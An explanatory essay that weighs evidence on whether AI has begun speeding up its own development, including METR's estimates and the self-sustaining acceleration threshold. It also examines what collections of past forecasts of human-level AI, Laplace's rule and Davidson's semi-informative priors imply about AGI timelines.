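All three figures are far beyond anything METR has measured. It found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. A system that could work alone for a month might therefore score about the same as one that could work for three days. METR needs longer tasks, and skilled people have to try each one, which may take them weeks.

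The faster trend also began too early to be good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. METR dates the trend from 2024, but Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025. More computing power and better training methods must explain most of the initial change, and they may explain much of the later change.

### Why the feedback may still be too weak

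Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress would now keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On the estimates they used, algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point, and research effort must grow by about the same percentage to find those improvements. An extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer.

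They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, three-fifths of what self-sustaining acceleration would require. They conclude that such acceleration has not begun, but that the feedback has been getting stronger.

Both numbers are rough. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR has found that developers can overestimate this, so the true gain may be smaller. The 15% assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of ten times and 2.5 times a year. If their other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7% at ten times a year, and a gain of 9% would already be enough. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

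Chan and colleagues relied on an earlier version of this work when they wrote that the gains had not reached the threshold, so the two papers' agreement on that point should count as one opinion.

Other evidence suggests that the effect was limited in the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI, which compiles the index, the best score rose by about 14 points a year in the two years to September and showed no sign of recent acceleration. Before METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress due to AI. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

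### How a company can be faster without a runaway

These findings are compatible, because making one part of a job much faster has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% of the time, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Anthropic has already had this problem, as Claude writes code so quickly that human review of it became a bottleneck.

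A company could also speed up while results on the research tasks that Naam looked at stayed flat, if its AI took over more of the easier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to produce "growth spurts", in which AI would quickly improve the parts of model-building that a computer can check, such as making a model cheaper to run. The gains would then run out unless AI also got better at the rest, such as designing new kinds of network.

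A company can also speed up once and then stay at the new speed. The main new evidence since October is METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding, since a doubling that had only just happened would not yet have been sustained. The estimate is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up its own development, but it does not show that this speedup will cause further ones.

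That depends on how recently the gain came. Suppose the doubled pace reflects twice as much effective research effort. If the increase was spread over the last 25 points of the capabilities index, or about 20 months, each point added less than 3%, far below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues think is necessary. If it all came in the last five points, each added about 15%, right at the threshold. METR's single estimate is consistent with both possibilities.

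The optimists and the doubters are also partly talking about different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work. The five-week calculation by Chan and colleagues begins only after AI has taken over all the work. The feedback could therefore be too weak today and strong enough in 2028, or r could turn out to be below 1 even after AI has taken over everything.

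### What would confirm or refute the claim

The claim of 2026 is much easier to test than Good's, which had no unit of measurement. Researchers can estimate how fast algorithms are improving, how much of the work AI does and how much each gain in capability adds to research. Chan and colleagues admit it is still tricky to define exactly when an explosion starts.

The claim would be confirmed most clearly if progress kept accelerating at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing. Leading companies are unlikely to try this, since they have been roughly tripling both every year. To work out how much of the progress those increases explain, outsiders need to know how each company divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. They suggest that companies randomly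 vary the labour and computing power they give teams and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

Short of that, several successive index points that each raised research productivity by well over 15% would be strong evidence for the claim. Algorithmic efficiency should also double in less and less time. A single fast year would not be enough, because a temporary speedup would look the same at first.

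The claim that AI has sped up its own development would be weaker if later assessments found that METR's doubling came mostly from extra computing power. The stronger claim, that a runaway is close, would look wrong if Claude came to lead nearly all of Anthropic's research and progress then settled at two or three times the old pace. That result would also count against Good's argument, because machines would be designing their successors without causing an intelligence explosion.

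Anthropic and METR could repeat their measurements within months, so some of this evidence may come soon. But the companies hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to require regular reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast it is progressing, and place auditors inside the companies. The forecast of months-long projects by mid-2028 is the closest these texts come to a dated claim, but METR cannot test it until it has tasks of that length.

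## What collections of past forecasts show, and what may be inferred from them

People who doubt the 2026 claims that human-level AI is near often reply that scientists have said so since the 1950s and have always been wrong. Collections of past forecasts help us judge that reply. The best-known collection began when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, had Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter search for statements about the future of AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

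Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed those 95 forecasts. After Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, the years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Seven forecasts named dates after 2100. Armstrong and colleagues later excluded those seven and calculated a standard deviation of 26 years for the rest.

About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 such forecasts among 62 by experts (34%) and 13 among 33 by non-experts (39%). A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during their career.

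The dates alone can't establish that motive. Someone who thought AGI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year would give even odds of its arriving within the next twenty years, no matter when they were asked. That person might be wrong, but would not be protecting a career. AI Impacts finds weak evidence that forecasts cluster around twenty years ahead, and little evidence that bias is the cause.

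Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the rest. The intervals between the forecasts and the dates they predicted looked much the same in both groups, so they thought it fairly likely that recent forecasts suffered from the same errors. This inference is weak because someone who predicted human-level machine intelligence within twenty years in 2010 may have had much better reasons than someone who made the same prediction in 1965.

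### The expert column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that forecasts by experts and non-experts could not be told apart, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help people forecast it. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public version of the data recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, but not who was an expert. The column for method had eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 forecasts were labelled "expert authority", the same as the supposed number of experts. The label seems to have meant that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, whoever made the forecast. Treating it as a list of experts would have counted a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion as an expert, but not an AI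 researcher who gave an argument for a date.

The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, but not the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions but not others. Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in 2014, so both papers contain the error.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what the forecasters did for a living:

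| Forecasters | AGI in 10 to 25 years | AGI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different, but they are very small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If those are the sizes, the first column compares seven AGI researchers with six other AI researchers, and chance could easily produce that gap. The survey by Müller and Bostrom is better evidence that the difference is real, because people at AGI conferences also gave earlier dates in that survey than other AI researchers did.

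A difference between experts' forecasts and other people's does not show that the experts are more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they understand it better, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The correction removes the evidence that expertise is useless, but it is not evidence that expertise helps.

The forecasts still cluster in the new analysis, but less tightly. A fifteen-year band contains 36% of all forecasts, compared with a ten-year band in the original analysis. It was always clear that forecasters disagreed widely.

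### Whether people forecast AGI for their own lifetimes

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful technology for about the last moment they could still benefit from it. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had looked at people who publicly predicted that human minds would be copied into computers. According to an account Kelly got from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, each of them expected this to happen around the time they turned seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

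For 55 of the forecasts of human-level AI, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the forecast dates (22%) fell within five years before or after the expected death. That is close to chance, since a ten-year window would contain 20% of the differences between forecast date and expected death if they were spread evenly over fifty years.

A simpler test is to compare forecasters' ages with how many years away they expected human-level AI to be. If the law held, a forecaster of 30 would expect a wait of about fifty years and a forecaster of 60 a wait of about twenty, so the wait would shorten steadily with age. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation between age and wait as -0.017, which is practically zero. The sample is small, so this result rules out a strong tendency but not a weak one.

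Individual forecasts can still seem to fit the idea that people predict machine intelligence for late in their own lives. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, the year by which he predicted a machine would pass the Turing test. But Good, born in 1916, guessed 1978, when he would be in his early sixties.

AI Impacts suggests that the law may hold for forecasts of copying minds, which might directly save a person from death, but not for forecasts of human-level AI, which might not do so directly. It also takes the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence the dates. That goes a little too far, because people can wish for things other than a longer life. Researchers of any age may want the field to succeed soon, and this would make all the forecast dates earlier without linking them to age.

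### How a forecast gets into a collection

Grace's group, AI Impacts, cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not really about general AI. It also added some forecasts that the original search had missed.

AI Impacts also recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year for which it implied the opposite. The medians were 2037 and 2033, respectively. Armstrong had used midpoints, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within 100 years" fifty years apart even if the speakers meant much the same thing. His method gave a median of 2030 both before and after the editing, so the central date depends little on these choices.

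What the collection shows may depend a great deal on who made the forecasts. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts, about 70%, came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s or knew people on them, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a blogger interested in the future of technology, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

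MIRI had links to the second and third groups. One of its founders belonged to the futurists' circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers tend to find forecasts by people close to them, and Muehlhauser thinks that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found a rather different set. He came across several forecasts in his own reading that were not in the collection. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) quotes an estimate by AI Impacts that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018, "of varying levels of quality". That total includes survey answers, but 65 still looks like a small and local sample by comparison.

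The forecasts may also be biased before anyone collects them, because of who makes them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's view of AI as partly knowledge and partly general optimism. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it, and the most hopeful are the most likely to work on AGI, so their dates will be earlier than their knowledge alone would justify. AI Impacts guesses that this makes the median around two decades earlier. That is close to the gap it found among forecasts made since 2000, where the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

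Among people with otherwise similar opinions, those who expect AI early have more reason to publish their dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five have no reason to, because they think it will not exist yet. Someone who searches the books will find five forecasts with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

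The real effect is probably smaller. AI Impacts compared public statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts concludes that statements run about a decade early, though the matching was rough. Survey respondents usually give the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to exist, while a writer who says that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it in 2040. Correcting for this difference would widen the gap.

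The 1972 poll, with a median forecast of fifty years, fits the same pattern when compared with the public forecasts of Simon and Minsky. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* suggests that experts who choose to publish a date differ from those who answer when asked. Armstrong and colleagues also mention this possibility, but call the poll a single data point supporting it.

Lists of famous forecasts are even more biased, because a forecast usually becomes famous by being both bold and wrong. A cautious forecast by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, for example, is rarely quoted to show what the pioneers believed. He wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work in close partnership for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

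These biases make the dates earlier than a wider group would have given, but they do not show how wrong the dates are. The optimists could be nearer the truth, and respondents to surveys of the wider field have recently expected some kinds of progress later than it came.

### Why experts get little practice

Armstrong and Sotala reproduce a list of ten conditions that affect how well experts perform, drawn from work by the psychologist James Shanteau. Experts tend to do well when a task repeats, when they soon find out whether they were right, when they can split the problem into parts, and when other experts agree about what they are looking at. They do badly on unique tasks without feedback.

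A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the result the next day, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 70% of the time. Somebody who forecasts AGI may wait thirty years for a result and will get only one. John Pierce raised the problem of waiting at a 1961 panel at MIT, replying "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" after Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read print, and even handwriting, faster than a person.

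The only condition Armstrong and Sotala found that clearly favoured AGI forecasters is that everyone expects them to make some errors. They also distinguish between "grind", where enough work will certainly solve the problem, and "insight", where somebody needs a new idea. People can estimate grind fairly well. Video game publishers often miss their release dates, but not usually by decades. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example, in 2012, was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that a proof was probably not close. If the proof announced in November 2026 is correct, it came 14 years later, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that in 2012.

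Armstrong and Sotala object that forecasts based on computer power treat AGI as grind, often without showing that it needs no new insight.

A forecaster can improve the conditions for good judgment by dividing the problem, building an explicit model and making short-term forecasts that can soon be tested. Moravec did the first two, and AI 2027 did all three. Many other forecasters did none of them. Armstrong and Sotala cite Good's guess of 1978 and a 2007 forecast by Armstrong himself as examples that relied only on feeling.

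This is a reason for wide uncertainty, but not for ignoring experts. AI Impacts points out that experts predict many things very well, including the outcomes of chemical reactions and the existence of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists described decades before they detected it. Nobody can measure how badly experts forecast AGI until it arrives.

### "Such claims have always failed"

The sceptic's reply to the claims of 2026 can be written as an argument with three premises:

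1. Every past claim that human-level machine intelligence was near has failed.
2. The new claim is of the same kind.
3. When every past claim of some kind has failed, the next one will probably fail as well.

The first premise is true only of forecasts that have expired. When Armstrong and Sotala published their collection of 95 forecasts, 15 had failed and the other 80 were still open. None had come true, but it would be wrong to report this as 95 failures or a success rate of zero in 95. The collection's median date is 2030, so about half of the forecasts are still open at the end of 2026.

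Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, the median date in the collection. The median forecast will have been exactly right, with about half of the dates too early and about half too late. Yet on the last day of 2029, every forecast whose date had passed would have been wrong. People would therefore see an unbroken record of failure shortly before AGI arrived, even if the forecasters as a group had been right.

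The second premise depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable, and the record doesn't show which class is right. The record is very poor for public claims that AGI is near, but mixed for researchers' forecasts of what AI will be able to do within a few years. Among the latter, those that missed recently have often predicted too little progress. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development belongs partly to each class, since it combines measurements of present systems with a forecast of where they will lead.

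The third premise is the weakest. It works for events that can repeat. A train that has been late every day for a year will probably be late tomorrow. But AGI can first arrive only once, and every forecast that expires before it does will fail, whether AGI is four years away or four hundred.

People sometimes quantify the argument by counting failed forecasts. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the next attempt a 1 in 17 chance after 15 failures and no successes. Finding 100 more failed forecasts from the same years in the archives would lower that chance to 1 in 117. But nothing about AI would have changed, because the forecasts were all about the same event.

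### What a new claim is worth

A better version of the argument is about the people who make the claims. If they said that AGI was near when it was not, perhaps they cannot tell. Bayes' rule shows what follows from this:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (chance of the claim if AGI is near ÷ chance of the claim if it is not)

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. If well-known scientists are just as likely to announce that AGI is near when it is as when it is not, the fraction in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the chance at 10%. The announcement is then no evidence for or against the claim that AGI is near.

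The sceptic may still be right that the claim will probably fail, since these figures give it a 90% chance of failing. But that chance was already 90% before anybody made the claim. The claim would be evidence against AGI being near only if scientists made such claims more often when AGI was far away than when it was near, and few people would argue that they do.

How close the fraction is to 1 depends on how often people make such claims when AGI is not near. Suppose some prominent scientist does so in 80% of the decades when AGI is not near. The top number cannot exceed 1, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and the 10% chance would rise to at most about 12%. The fact that some prominent scientist says AGI is near is therefore very weak evidence that it is.

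The old forecasts give some support for a fraction near 1. If forecasters could tell that a fixed date was approaching, their intervals would shrink by about one year every year. AI Impacts found no sign of this. Forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar intervals, and the correlation between a forecast's year and its interval was only 0.13, with later forecasts tending towards slightly longer intervals. The exception is six forecasts from before 1980, whose intervals were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a change to appear, and the collection provides almost no evidence about forecasters since 2012.

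A more specific observation can be stronger evidence. Some scientist has nearly always been optimistic, but researchers in general less often bring their dates forward sharply. Respondents to the surveys by Grace and colleagues did so between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years. If a shift like that is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, it raises a 10% chance that AGI is near to 25%. Nobody has the data to check the factor of three, because no period shortly before AGI has been observed, or at least recognised as one.

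### An estimate from the years without AGI

Davidson (2021) used years rather than forecasts as evidence in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI, but nothing about what the programs could do. Davidson then asked what chance this person should give to AGI in the coming years.

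In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The person assumes a chance p for the first year, which is like having already seen one imaginary success and b = 1/p - 1 imaginary failures. That is one failure if p is 1/2 and 299 if p is 1/300. Every real year without AGI adds another failure.

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 such years. For p = 1/2, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/72, so the chance of another failure is 71/72. The following year it is 72/73, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions from 71/72 to 80/81 gives a 71/81 chance of ten more failures. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

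After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next m years is m/(b + n + m). With p = 1/300, n = 70 and m = 10, this gives 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. The table shows the result for several starting assumptions.

| Assumed chance in the first year | Even odds of AGI by | Chance within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years, as seen in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
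| 1/2 | 1957 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 2005 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 2955 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly reduce the first estimate and hardly affect the last, because they would be very surprising to someone who thought in 1956 that AGI might well arrive within a year, but barely surprising to someone who expected to wait about three centuries. If the field had been going for only 35 years, the estimate for p = 1/300 would be 2.9% instead of 2.6%.

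Past failure alone therefore can't justify giving AGI a very low chance in the next decade. Davidson argues that an estimate below roughly 5% for 2020 to 2036, the period his own forecast covered, had to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Choosing the starting assumption

Laplace's rule corresponds to p = 1/2, which Davidson rejects. The rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

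He looked for a better value in the histories of other projects. The reference class he found most relevant was technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build and that experts consider feasible. He listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. His optimistic estimate for AGI was a 50% chance within 50 years, or about 1/50 in the first year. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his cautious estimate was a 25% chance within 100 years, or about 1/300 in the first year. He had better data on notable mathematical conjectures, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but they seemed much less like AGI. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that he thought the first-year chance should be below 1/130.

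Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all these arguments fairly weak. Across that range, the estimate for the ten years from 2026 runs from 0.9% to 5.6%. Choosing a different reference class can change the estimate more than the seventy years of evidence do.

The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson also counted trials by researchers' working years and by growth in computing power. He expected both to rise quickly, which would fit more trials into the years before 2036. With a middling starting assumption, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' years and 15% using computing power. His overall estimate, which mixed these methods and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The 15% cannot simply be carried over to 2026, because the growth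 in computing since his estimate has also added many failed trials.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, called the method useless, arguing that there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. The objection is fair if the trials are taken literally. But a first-year chance of 1/300 also amounts to even odds that AGI would take no more than 299 years of work, which is easier to judge. People can argue about whether that was a reasonable expectation in 1956 without believing that each year of research is a random trial.

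### Adding what is known now

The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI can do, which most people would consider the most important evidence. Davidson lists this omission as a weakness of the method. In 2021 he thought including this evidence would lower the estimate for the next few years, because the best systems at the time were far less capable than AGI.

Bayes' rule can update these estimates with the evidence that has appeared since. Suppose that the results of 2025 and 2026, taken together, are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. The 2.6% then becomes 21%, and the 12% becomes 58%. If the results are only twice as likely, they become 5% and 22%.

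People who think that success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about other work will choose a factor close to 2, or even below it, while those who accept METR's estimate that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and expect the gains to continue, will choose a larger one. The history of failed forecasts does not settle which group is right.

Readers should not count the same evidence twice. If the head of an AI company cites a new benchmark result as a reason to think AGI is near, a reader who has already taken that result into account should adjust their estimate only for whatever else the company head knows.
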